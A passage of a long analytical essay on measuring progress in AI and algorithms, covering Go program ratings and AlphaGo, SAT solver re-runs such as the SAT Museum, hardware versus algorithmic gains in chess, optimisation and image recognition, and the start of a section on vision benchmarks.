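It is fairly clear that the jump was about five KGS ranks. On DeepMind's chart, AlphaGo is about 1,200 points above Crazy Stone, and each rank is 230 points. The handicap games suggest a similar gap. DeepMind's four-stone handicap was worth three free moves, because White kept the usual compensation for moving second. The single-machine AlphaGo still won 77 percent of the games, which adds almost one more rank, so it was about four ranks ahead. The version on many machines beat the single-machine one 77 percent of the time, which adds a fifth rank. Since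 the single-machine AlphaGo and its rivals ran on identical machines, extra hardware explains only about one of the five ranks.

In 2013 Grace estimated that Go programs improved by about one stone a year, so five ranks equal about five years of progress. That is close to the four-year jump AI Impacts found in chess in 2008, and well below its ten-year threshold for a large break.

AlphaGo was roughly on the long-run trend, not five years ahead of it. Zen beat a 9-dan professional with a four-stone handicap in March 2012. At an improvement of one stone a year, programs would have matched such players in about March 2016, which is when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. In 2011 Yamashita had extended the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, only a year too early. The public programs fell behind the trend after 2012, and AlphaGo closed the gap all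 at once. Whether that jump counts as a break in the trend depends on whether the trend starts in the 1980s or in 2012.

Grace (2020), writing for AI Impacts, covered the longest period. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* estimates that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner level, before 1987, to superhuman level in 2017. This counts against the idea that AI passed through the human range suddenly. But the total doesn't show whether programs gained the last few ranks quickly, which is what Yudkowsky's argument is about. The early date is uncertain because it relies on informed guesses from the programmer David Fotland and a Go wiki. Fotland warned that early programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

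The stronger evidence for a break comes from the two years after the Fan Hui match. DeepMind's ratings rose from about 3100 to about 3700 for the version that beat Lee Sedol, and to 5185 for AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) put AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players. At 230 points per KGS rank, the total rise of about 2,000 points equals about nine ranks in two years. But that conversion comes from amateur play, and the upper part of the scale depends on games between closely related programs, which may exaggerate differences in strength, as Tomic suspected in chess. The record supports a sharp acceleration after 2015 but does not establish its size in handicap stones.

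### Ratings since AlphaGo

Other programmers soon built neural-network programs, and many connected them to CGOS. GNU Go's fixed rating did not keep the ratings at the top of the list steady. In January 2021 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, connected a new version that beat a version from three years earlier in almost every game but had a lower rating (*CGOS rating has drifted a lot*). Coulom then connected a program with the same neural network and hardware as the old version. On the list that Yamashita (2021) posted in *CGOS source on github*, this program had 3618 points and the old version had 4065. Coulom concluded that the scale had drifted by about 450 points and called the all-time ranks "a bit meaningless".

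Coulom suspected that the cause was the loss of Monte Carlo programs, most of which had left the server. They easily beat GNU Go and easily lost to the newer neural-network programs, so their games had linked the ratings of the two. Direct games between a neural-network program and GNU Go reveal little about the difference in strength, because the neural-network program always wins. Yamashita had seen something similar in shogi, or Japanese chess, where a leading woman professional had a rating of 1578 from all her games and 1286 from her games against men alone. Women and men rarely played each other, so few games linked their ratings.

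Yamashita tried removing games that programs had lost on time and games between versions of the same program. That cut the data from 731,369 games to 592,249, but the old Crazy Stone was still rated above the much stronger new one. Some rating errors arise because many programs misjudge ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. As a result, A may beat B and B beat C while A loses to C, which a single rating per program cannot represent. David Wu, who wrote the program KataGo, suggested starting games from varied positions in professional play, as chess testers do, but thought it more important to keep a variety of programs connected for years.

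Yamashita also fixed the rating of a second program near the top of the list, a version of Leela Zero, raising it from 3102 to 3670 to match a rating calculated from all the games. Volunteers still maintain the system, and ecosyste.ms' *Computer Go Server* records changes to one copy of the server's code as late as November 2025. But CGOS plays games slowly. In October 2023 folkertvanheusden, a hobbyist with programs on the 9×9 list, wrote in *ratings list* that a precise rating would take thousands of games and therefore years on the server, and had written separate tournament software to play them at home.

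## What is learned by running old and new solvers on the same problems?

Rating lists compare programs through shared opponents. Programs that solve logic problems have no opponents, but researchers can keep the old programs and rerun them on the same problems years later. They have done this several times for Boolean satisfiability (SAT).

A SAT problem is a list of conditions, or clauses, on variables that can each be true or false. A solver has to find values that meet every clause, or establish that no such values exist. Here are three clauses on the variables A, B and C:

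- A, or B
- not A, or C
- not B, or not C

If A is true, the second clause makes C true, and the third then makes B false. These values satisfy all three clauses, so the problem is satisfiable. Adding the clauses "not A, or B" and "A, or not B" forces A and B to be equal. The first clause then makes both true, the second makes C true, and the third fails, so the longer list is unsatisfiable.

Three variables have eight combinations of values, but each extra variable doubles the number, and 300 variables have about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Solvers therefore need ways to avoid trying them all. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) points out that SAT is the textbook case of a problem that is hard in theory, yet solvers now handle it well enough for everyday use in technology. Engineers use these solvers to check chip designs and software, among other things.

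### Why yearly contests gave no continuous record

SAT researchers held their first contest in 1992 and have run a regular series since 2002. Each contest compares that year's entrants fairly, but the organisers change most of the problems every time, and often the computers and time limits too.

In *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024) ran the winners of many contests on one type of machine. On the 400 problems from 2023, the 2023 winner solved 285 and the 2022 winner solved 232. The 2022 winner solved 281 of the 400 problems from its own year, so comparing each winner's score on its own year's problems would hide most of this improvement.

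Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown avoided this difficulty by running 69 solvers on 1,076 industrial problems from contests since 2007, all on identical hardware. The 2017 AI Index plotted the results. *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time* (Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues, 2018), which Hoos and Leyton-Brown co-wrote, includes the same collection and covers five contests between 2007 and 2014. Across all their tests, the team could not build 22 solvers and could not run three others. Of these 25, 19 came from 2007 to 2011, so the earlier years may look a little weaker than they were. The team also left out portfolios, which combine several solvers.

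Biere and colleagues' data cover the same five contests, but on a larger collection of 5,355 problems from the contests' history. The industrial winners of 2007, 2009, 2011, 2013 and 2014 solved 48, 56, 60, 63 and 65 percent of them. The share solved rose by about four percentage points a year from 2007 to 2009, two from 2009 to 2011, just over one from 2011 to 2013, and just over two from 2013 to 2014.

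### Which solver gets the credit?

Most of the best solver's score in a given year may come from problems that older solvers could already solve. Kotthoff and colleagues wanted to credit each solver with what it added at the time. They started from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios* (Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2016) had already applied this rule to SAT solvers.

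To calculate it, imagine the solvers joining a team one at a time. Each gets credit for the problems that the team could not solve before it joined. The Shapley value is a solver's average credit over every possible joining order. The dated version uses only the orders in which older solvers join before newer ones. Kotthoff and colleagues illustrate the difference with four solvers and three problems:

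| Solver | Year | Problems solved | Ordinary value | Dated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2015 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Q | 2015 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| R | 2016 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
| S | 2017 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

P and R both solve problem 1. Each joins first in half of all orders, so the ordinary value gives each half a point. Under the dated rule, P always joins first and gets the whole point. If two solvers from the same year solve a new problem, they share the point equally.

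The rule changed the rankings considerably. On randomly generated problems, the 2014 solver dimetheus fell from first by the ordinary value to ninth by the dated value, while two solvers from 2007, March-KS and KCNFS, rose from near the bottom to near the top.

The dated values for one year add up to roughly the number of problems that became solvable that year (speed has a very small effect on the score). On the random problems, this total was largest in 2009, fell almost to zero in 2013 and recovered in 2014. Kotthoff and colleagues concluded that progress had slowed. However, some slowing is expected with any frozen problem set, because each success leaves fewer problems to solve for the first time. The measure also gives R no credit, although R lets a user replace two programs with one. It measures what the field as a whole could do, so it can miss large improvements in the best single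 program.

### Theorem provers and a moving scale

Theorem provers are programs that search for a proof that a statement follows from given assumptions. Their main collection of test problems, TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), gives each problem a difficulty rating, which is the share of current provers that fail to solve it. Ratings run from 0, when every prover solves the problem, to 1, when none can. Because the group of provers changes, the rating of an unchanged problem can rise when new provers join.

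Suppose there are ten problems and four provers, and each prover solves problems 1 to 6. Two specialised provers then join, and each solves only problems 6, 7 and 8:

| Problems | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 and 8 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 9 and 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The field can now solve eight problems instead of six, yet the average difficulty has risen. The 2017 AI Index plotted the reverse of this rating, called "tractability", which is the share of current provers that solve a problem, averaged over many problems. In the example, tractability falls from 60 to 50 percent. Tractability equals the share of problems that the average prover solves, so adding a useful specialist can lower it. A fall in the AI Index chart doesn't necessarily mean that theorem proving got worse. The SAT re-runs avoid this issue because a solver's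 count of solved problems doesn't depend on which other solvers took part.

### Old solvers on new computers

Running every solver on one machine removes the effect of hardware. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) wanted to measure that effect too. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, they ran old solvers on a computer from 2019 and new solvers on one from 1999, with 900 seconds per problem, to see which combination solved more problems.

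Suitable problems were hard to find. A set from the early 1990s was so easy that a modern solver finished nearly every problem in under a second, while many recent contest problems were too large for the old computer. The final set had 200 problems, drawn mostly from contests in 2009 and 2012. In the first version of the experiment, the three old solvers on the new computer solved 71, 76 and 93 problems, and the three new solvers on the old computer solved 77, 98 and 106.

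Some of the old solvers' answers were wrong. In Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), *The SAT Museum*, the experiment is dismissed as "bogus" partly for this reason. The 2001 solver zChaff had taken a tenth of a second to report that one unsatisfiable problem was satisfiable. Fichte and colleagues published a revised version in which they checked the answers and replaced two of the old solvers. These are the average numbers solved in the revised version:

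| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three solvers from 2003 | 41 | 91 |
| Three solvers from 2016 and 2019 | 92 | 186 |

The new solvers' lead shrank from about 14 problems to 2. Biere and colleagues argue that removing the wrong answers makes the new solvers look much better, but the replacement solvers were also stronger than the ones they replaced. If a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers solves it, the old solvers on the new computer win 134 to 124.

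New hardware and new software added more together than separately. Either one alone added about 50 problems to the original 41, but together they added 145, so the gain can't be credited half to each. The new computer let the old solvers solve about 50 more problems and the new solvers nearly 95 more. The winner of the 2019 contest solved just 72 problems on the old computer, while Glucose, a solver from 2016, solved 105. Fichte and colleagues suspect that the winner's design was too closely tuned to modern hardware.

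The near-tie also depends on which solvers count as old. The old solvers date from 2003, four years after the old computer. By then solvers had adopted clause learning, in which a solver that reaches a dead end adds a clause to avoid repeating the mistake. Two solvers from 1998 and 2000, satz and sato, solved only 9 and 19 problems even on the 2019 computer. If they had represented the old software, the new solvers would have won easily. Programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth show a similar pattern. The simplest, without clause learning, solved 6 problems on each computer, while one with clause learning solved 30 on the old computer and 98 on the new one.

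### The SAT museum

The SAT Museum is the most complete of these re-runs. Biere and colleagues collected the winners of past contests and some other important solvers, and ran them on 2016 hardware with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. They wanted to answer prominent researchers who had said that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in almost two decades.

Much of the work was finding and repairing old code. Links no longer worked, and some authors had to search their old computers for copies. Some programs cut off long clauses without warning, which changed the problem and led to wrong answers. The museum's patches total 9,758 lines.

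The table shows how many problems some of the solvers solved. The figures for the 2011 problems come from Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*, and the rest from the 2024 talk:

| Solver | 2011 set (300) | 2022 set (400) | 2023 set (400) | Historical set (5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1, 1992 | 19 | 14 | 51 | 831 |
| Grasp, 1997 | 35 | 7 | 15 | 795 |
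| BerkMin, 2003 | 125 | 77 | 62 | 2,142 |
| MiniSat, 2008 | 193 | 190 | 141 | 3,027 |
| Lingeling, 2014 | 203 | 205 | 176 | 3,470 |
| MapleLCM, 2019 | 235 | 245 | 203 | 3,703 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk, 2022 | 249 | 281 | 232 | 3,930 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL, 2023 | – | 272 | 285 | 3,906 |

Newer solvers nearly always solve more problems than older ones, whichever problem set is used. Most yearly gains are small, with larger jumps every three to five years. One jump came around 2005, when solvers began to simplify the problem before searching for an answer. The smallest set, 100 problems from 2002, no longer separates the best programs, because the winners from 2019 to 2022 all solved 80.

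The direction of the improvement is more certain than its size, which depends on the problems used. The 2022 winner solves twice as many of the 2011 problems as BerkMin does, and 3.6 times as many of the 2022 problems.

### Do the problems favour newer solvers?

Laurent Simon, one of the founders of the modern contests, suggested that recent methods of choosing problems might favour recent solvers. Biere and colleagues reply that newer solvers also win on the 2011 problems, which the organisers chose before those solvers existed. This answers the objection about selection well, but developers test new ideas on past contest problems, so a solver from 2022 may still have an advantage on the 2011 set.

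The museum's results suggest that practice on the test problems may contribute to small differences between solvers. The 2022 winner solved 290 of the 2021 problems, which its developers could use, while the 2021 winner solved 284. On the 2022 problems, which neither team had seen, the 2022 winner solved 281 and the 2021 winner solved 284. Gaps this small could be due to chance, and they give no clear evidence of progress in that year. Practice can hardly explain why both winners solved more than three times as many problems as BerkMin.

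New problems have their own bias, because contestants submit many of them. The 2023 winner solved 53 more problems than the 2022 winner on the 2023 set but 9 fewer on the 2022 set. Its main new technique adds variables to a problem so that fewer clauses are needed, and Biere and colleagues say that teams had arguably submitted problems that suited such techniques. A comparison with the 2019 version of CaDiCaL, an earlier solver of the same family, supports this. The 2023 winner solved 29 more problems than CaDiCaL on the 2023 set but only 6 more on the 2022 set. The organisers accept at most 14 problems from any one group, but this limit doesn't help much if several groups favour the same kind of problem.

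A fairer test would use problems that are newer than both solvers and come from people who wrote neither. Results from outside the contests are mixed. According to Biere and colleagues, Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva compared contest winners from 2016 to 2020 with the much older MiniSat on MaxSAT, a related task where the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. They found improvement on only two families of problems. In another application, CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a wide margin. Biere and colleagues acknowledge an interest in the outcome, since all of them enter or help run the contests. The evidence for large progress on contest-style problems is strong, but it doesn't guarantee the same gains elsewhere.

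### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some of the problems and one of the solvers in the 2025 contest linked it to earlier years. According to the organisers of the SAT Competition, 100 of the 400 problems came from the museum's historical set, 184 were new, and 116 were older submissions that no contest had used. The University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* (2024) records that a new version of the solver Kissat won all three main categories in 2024. Biere, Faller and colleagues entered essentially the same version in 2025, as they describe in *CaDiCaL, Gimsatul, IsaSAT and Kissat Entering the SAT Competition 2025* (2025), but another program, AE-Kissat-MAB, came first on satisfiable problems. This is direct evidence of some progress in a year, at least on the satisfiable problems in that set.

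SAtRes (2026), a research group that also competes, reported that the 2026 winner among solvers that use a single processor core was satsuma-iter+kissat, which solved 276 problems in up to 5,000 seconds each. The best solver on 32 cores solved 300 in up to 1,000 seconds each. The 2025 parallel winner solved 337 with the same time limit, but this doesn't mean that solvers got worse, because the 2025 machines ran 64 threads, the problems were different, and the 2026 rules in the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* allowed anywhere from 300 to 600 problems. Extending the museum's record to 2026 would require running the new winners on its older problems, on the same hardware as before.

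## How much progress came from algorithms and how much from hardware?

A new program may beat an old one because it uses a better method or runs on a faster computer. Algorithmic progress is the improvement due to the method, meaning better performance from the same amount of computing. Researchers measure it in two ways.

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to run an older and a newer program on the same machine and compare their scores, which gives the gain in rating points, problems solved or whatever unit the task uses. Another is to fix the score and compare how much computing each program needs to reach it. This gives the gain as equivalent computing power, which can be compared directly with hardware gains. Speed gains multiply, so they are easiest to count in doublings. If algorithms became 8 times faster while hardware became 64 times faster, algorithms doubled in speed three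 times and hardware six times, so the algorithmic gain was half as large in doublings.

### Grace's six domains

In 2013, Grace compared the gains from algorithms and hardware across six fields. In her report, which she called a collection of first glances, she concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware. Her data came mostly from other people's contests, rating lists and talks.

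For SAT, Grace took 189 practical and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive contests between 2007 and 2011. On average, the best time in the later contest was 65 percent of the best time two years before, a reduction of 19 percent a year. Her summary gives a lower range of 5 to 15 percent. Times fell by 24 percent a year for problems that had first taken more than 100 seconds, and by 9 percent a year for those that had taken less than one second. Examples picked afterwards to illustrate progress showed much faster improvement. One problem on a list by the SAT researcher João Marques-Silva took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, on unknown hardware.

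Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Grace thought hardware could account for about half of that. Go programs had gained about a stone a year, and she credited hardware with about half of that too. In tests she cites, doubling a Go program's computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. If a stone is worth 230 points, as on the KGS server, gaining half a stone a year from hardware would require computing power to double more than once a year, so her estimate for Go seems high. It could still be right if programmers also moved to bigger machines, or if a stone was worth fewer points among the weak early programs.

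The record for factoring a large number into primes had grown from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or 5.5 digits a year. But the computing used for each record had also risen about ten-thousand-fold since 1990, so Grace could not tell how much of the growth came from better methods.

Her figures for physics simulations come from a 2004 report by Keyes and colleagues, which argued for more investment in them. In fusion research, software had contributed about as much as hardware. For one family of magnetic models, faster computers had brought a thousandfold gain between 1970 and 1995, and better algorithms had brought a further ten-million-fold gain.

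Mixed integer programming means finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to send on each route. Successive versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver for such problems, roughly doubled in speed every year from 1991 to 2007 on a set of 1,852 real examples.

In machine learning, Grace mostly found accuracy figures, with no way to separate out the contribution of hardware. Programs that work out the grammar of sentences improved from 60–77 percent accuracy in 1989 to 90 percent in 1992, but had reached only 93.2 percent by 2008. She described progress in the field as steeply diminishing in percentage terms, though progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up.

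### How solid was the 50 to 100 percent?

Grace's main method was to estimate how much of a field's total progress faster computers would have produced on their own, and credit the rest to algorithms. The final range is a judgement based on the fields where she could do this, not a calculated average.

The fields vary more than the range suggests. Suppose hardware doubles in speed every two years, or half a doubling a year. Mixed integer programming, with a full doubling a year from algorithms, then gained twice as much from algorithms as from hardware. A 19 percent annual cut in SAT solving time is 0.3 doublings a year, or about 60 percent of the hardware gain. Using the 10 percent cut that Grace gives in her conclusion would lower that share to 30 percent.

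Grace warned that her choice of fields could bias the result. People tend to write about algorithms that are improving quickly and to build benchmarks for qualities that are easy to measure, and these qualities may improve faster than the ones users care about. She advised readers to treat many of the estimates as optimistic and to trust contests more than examples chosen in hindsight. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated the 50 to 100 percent figure "with low confidence".

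### Why subtraction fails in chess

The SSDF chess rating list has enough data to estimate how much of the gain came from hardware and how much from algorithms. On its 2019 list, the Super Constellation of 1984 has 1,636 points with a 4 MHz processor, and Rybka 2.3.1, the leader at the end of 2007, has 2,922 points with a 1,200 MHz one. The rating rose by 1,286 points while clock speed rose 300-fold, or 8.2 doublings. By SSDF's rule of 70 points per doubling, hardware accounts for 576 points, or 45 percent of the gain, and algorithms for the other 55 percent.

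But clock speed doesn't measure how much work a processor does in each cycle. If the newer processor did ten times as much, hardware speed doubled 11.6 times, which was worth 809 points, or 63 percent. VandeWettering (2014), in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, describes a similar calculation by Bob Hyatt, who wrote the program Crafty. On equal hardware, Crafty's 2010 version was 360 points stronger than its 1995 version. At 80 points per doubling, a thousandfold increase in speed would have added about 800 points, so software contributed about a third of the total. Hyatt doubted the two figures but thought their ratio was about right.

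All these calculations assume that every doubling is worth the same number of points. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, tested this with Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016. Hippke had it play against itself with half the thinking time, then halved the time again, and so on for 12 halvings. These are some of the results:

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points lost in the latest halving |
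|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | – |
| 8.7 million | 3288 | 14 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 35 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

A doubling at the bottom of the table adds 24 times as many points as one at the top. The 12 halvings lowered the rating by 1,399 points in total, while the 70-point rule predicts 840. Individual steps are noisy because some rest on only 100 games, and matches between copies of one program tend to exaggerate differences, but the flattening is far too large to be due to chance. Hardware's share of the progress therefore depends on where the programs were on this curve, and another program may have a different curve.

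Programmers also write for the computers they have, which makes the two sources of progress harder to separate. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano divided progress into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He offered prizes for two experiments to separate them. In the first, testers would reduce a new program's computing power until it could only just beat an old program running on its original hardware. This would measure how much software had improved at the old program's level of play. In the second, testers would increase the old program's computing power until it could beat the new program on modern hardware. This would measure the improvement plus the adaptation. Christiano imagined that the new program might need only a hundredth of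 the old hardware in the first test, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new hardware in the second, in which case 100-fold and 10,000-fold would both be correct measures of software progress.

Chess search shows how such a gap can arise. In *Hardware vs Software*, michiguel quotes another forum member's estimate that each extra move of lookahead multiplies the number of positions by 40 in a plain search, but by only 6 with alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the choice. On this estimate, pruning reduces the number of positions by a factor of about 44 with two moves of lookahead and about 88,000 with six. How much computing power pruning saves therefore depends on how deep the computer can search.

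Hippke tried both of Christiano's directions. Stockfish 8 on a good 1997 home computer would have played at about the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue that year. Home computers running the programs of their day did not reach that level until about 2006. Hippke had earlier estimated, in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), that a 1994 computer would be enough, but that estimate used a cruder measure of processor speed.

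The opposite test, running an old engine on new hardware, was harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke ran Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, on a modern computer. It lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish, so the results could not be used to estimate how much more computing it needed to match Stockfish. A comparison over a shorter period worked better. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home processors became about eight times faster over the same years, so software contributed about five doublings and hardware about three.

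Hippke also calculated hardware's share of the progress in rating points. Eight times more computing gave Stockfish 3 an extra 189 points, and the gap between the two versions was 379 points on the CCRL list or 631 in the developers' own tests. Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50 percent of the progress. However, both gaps come from games on equal hardware, so they measure only software progress. The 189 points should be added to each gap to get the total, which reduces hardware's share to between 23 and 33 percent.

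Hyatt credited hardware with two thirds of the gain, while its share is a third or less in Hippke's data. These estimates don't necessarily conflict, because Hyatt assumed a thousandfold gain in speed and Hippke assumed only an eightfold one. Hippke's programs also played at levels where extra speed adds few points.

### Wider samples of algorithms

One reader told Christiano that chess was a poor guide to other fields, because a task has a long and steady record only if no breakthrough has solved it. The best answer to this worry is a broader sample. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, describe one by Sherry and Thompson (2021), who used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace families of algorithms. Each family consists of the known methods for one problem. About half of the families had improved little or not at all. The rest had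 usually improved as fast as hardware or faster, at least on problems of moderate size.

This supports Grace's warning about selection. Her figures describe algorithms that people were actively improving, and a randomly chosen algorithm would probably have improved less.

Erdil and Besiroglu also report a direct re-test of one of Grace's fields, in which Koch and colleagues (2022) ran old and new solvers on old and new machines to measure progress between 2001 and 2020. Hardware became about 20 times faster, while algorithms became about 9 times faster for linear programs, which have no whole-number requirement, and about 50 times faster for mixed integer programs. Measured in doublings, the algorithmic gain was 73 percent as large as the hardware gain for linear programs and 131 percent as large for mixed integer programs. A 50-fold gain over two decades is one doubling every three to four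 years, much slower than the yearly doubling in Grace's CPLEX data. The periods and problems differ, so her figure may have been right for the 1990s, but it did not hold as a trend.

### Image recognition

Grace could not separate the effects of hardware and algorithms in machine learning. Hernandez and Brown (2020) later did so by holding performance fixed at the level of AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. According to Epoch AI, they rebuilt 15 well-known models and found that the computing needed to train a network to that level had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. Hardware that doubled in speed every two years would have improved about 11-fold in that time.

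Erdil and Besiroglu, who worked with Epoch AI, objected that the split between algorithms and hardware depends on which score is chosen as the target. An old method can reach an easy target with a little more computing, so new methods seem to add little, but it may never reach a hard one. Using their own model of progress, they calculated that the computing needed halved every 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88 percent.

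To avoid choosing a target, they fitted one formula to the published results of more than a hundred ImageNet models. Accuracy depends on an effective amount of computing, *C*, and a similar quantity for data, where

C = α<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>year</sub> × (year − 2012) + α<sub>compute</sub> × log(compute)

A year of algorithmic progress therefore has the same effect as a certain amount of extra computing. Better algorithms match the effect of doubling computing power in log(2) × α<sub>compute</sub> / α<sub>year</sub> years. With their estimates of 0.154 for α<sub>compute</sub> and 0.159 for α<sub>year</sub>, this is about eight months. Their final figure, averaged over repeated resampling of the data, is nine months, with a 95 percent range of 4 to 25 months. That range includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

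Erdil and Besiroglu then divided the credit using Shapley values, the averaging rule that researchers had also applied to SAT solvers. They attributed to algorithms 65 percent of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet50, an influential 2015 network, but only 25 percent of the improvement between two later models. Epoch AI summarises the overall split as about 45 percent computing, 45 percent algorithms and 10 percent data. "Computing" here means all the computing used in training, so it reflects larger budgets as well as faster chips.

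### Gains that depend on scale

The formula above treats a better algorithm as a multiplier, so a method that gives a small model a tenfold gain also gives a large one a tenfold gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had earlier estimated that training algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues switched individual improvements on and off in small models. Together, the changes they tested accounted for only a factor of 7.9. Adding estimates from the literature for changes they did not test brought the total to about 76.

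Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods whose advantage over older ones grows with computing. The clearest case is the Transformer, a network design from 2017 that replaced an older one called the LSTM. If the old design's prediction error falls as *K*<sup>−a</sup> with training computing *K*, and the new design's falls as *K*<sup>−b</sup>, with *b* larger than *a*, then the computing the new design needs to match the old one grows only as *K*<sup>a/b</sup>. The saving, measured as a ratio, therefore grows as *K*<sup>1−a/b</sup>. In a hypothetical case where *a* is two thirds of *b*, a thousandfold increase in computing makes the saving ten times larger.

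In their experiments, the Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at an easy level of performance to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the curves to 2023 training budgets gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. Counted in doublings, about 88 percent of that gain comes from switching to Transformers and better balancing a model's size with the amount of text it learns from. The 2023 figure is extrapolated from networks with at most 29 million parameters and is sensitive to the estimated curve for the LSTM.

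The pace of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM, because the gap widens as compute budgets grow, but it doesn't rise at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. Christiano's third category, software adapted to bigger computers, has the same effect in chess.

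*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts this finding but adds that researchers may have developed methods that suit large budgets because budgets were growing. With fixed budgets, they might have found more improvements for small models. *Is there "Secret Sauce'' in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested whether the gain from extra computing changed over time among language models from late 2022 onward. The estimated changes were all positive, but none was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against Gundlach and colleagues, since the models studied came years after the switch to Transformers.

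### How far Grace's conclusion has changed

The later measurements can be put in Grace's terms by counting doublings. For the last three rows, the hardware gain assumes a doubling every two years:

| Task and period | Gain from algorithms | Gain from hardware | Algorithms relative to hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, 2001–2020 | 9× | 20× | 73% |
| Mixed integer programs, 2001–2020 | 50× | 20× | 131% |
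| Chess (Stockfish), 2013–2021 | 32× | 8× | 167% |
| Image labelling at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 44× | 11× | 156% |
| Language models, small budgets, 2012–2023 | 20× | 45× | 79% |
| Language models, 2023 budgets, 2012–2023 | 3,360× | 45× | 213% |

Algorithms and hardware are still of the same order of importance in most of these cases, as Grace found, but her upper limit of 100 percent now looks too low for heavily researched tasks. Results within a single field can also fall inside or outside her range depending on model size, as the two rows for language models show.

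The comparison changes again if "hardware" includes spending. Developers bought more chips as well as faster ones, and the computing used for language models rose about ten-million-fold in the period that Gundlach and colleagues discuss. On a logarithmic scale, a 3,360-fold gain from algorithms is about 50 percent as large as that increase, and a 22,000-fold gain is about 62 percent as large, which puts the comparison back within Grace's range.

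Researchers still disagree widely about the current rate of algorithmic progress. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 6. Grace had collected her data to learn how fast AI might improve once it was doing the research itself. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether such progress could keep accelerating without more computing or more human researchers, and found that it did in 49 percent of simulations. Knowing the rate of algorithmic progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

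## What happened to the record when computer vision changed its benchmarks?

Between 2004 and 2014, object-recognition researchers adopted four main benchmarks: Caltech-101, PASCAL VOC, the ImageNet challenge and COCO. Scores on these benchmarks are harder to connect than those of chess programs or SAT solvers, because vision systems learn from labelled photographs and each benchmark comes with its own. To run an old system on a new benchmark, researchers must either retrain it, which makes it a somewhat different system, or test it on kinds of pictures it never learned from.

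### Caltech-101

In September 2003, Li, Andreetto and Ranzato collected pictures of objects in 101 categories, with about 50 pictures in most categories (*Caltech 101*, 2022). A system learned from a fixed number of examples per category, such as 30, and then had to name the category of new pictures. The metric was the share of correct answers, averaged over the categories.

Ponce, Berg and colleagues report in *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* that the best score rose from 17 percent in 2004 to about 60 percent in 2006. The 2004 score was barely better than the 16 percent achieved by a crude method that compared greyscale versions of the pictures.

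Ponce and colleagues doubted that the rise reflected much progress in recognising objects. Most pictures showed one object in the centre, at a standard size and angle, with little behind it. When they averaged all the pictures in a category, the result was often still recognisable, whereas pictures with varied layouts would have blended into an even blur. A system could exploit this regularity and then fail on ordinary photographs. The three best methods worked in completely different ways but had nearly the same score, so the benchmark gave little guidance about which approach was better. Researchers had also worked with the pictures long enough to tune their systems to them. Ponce and colleagues suggested that Caltech-101 might soon stop being useful, even though the best systems still got about 40 percent of the answers wrong.

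### PASCAL VOC

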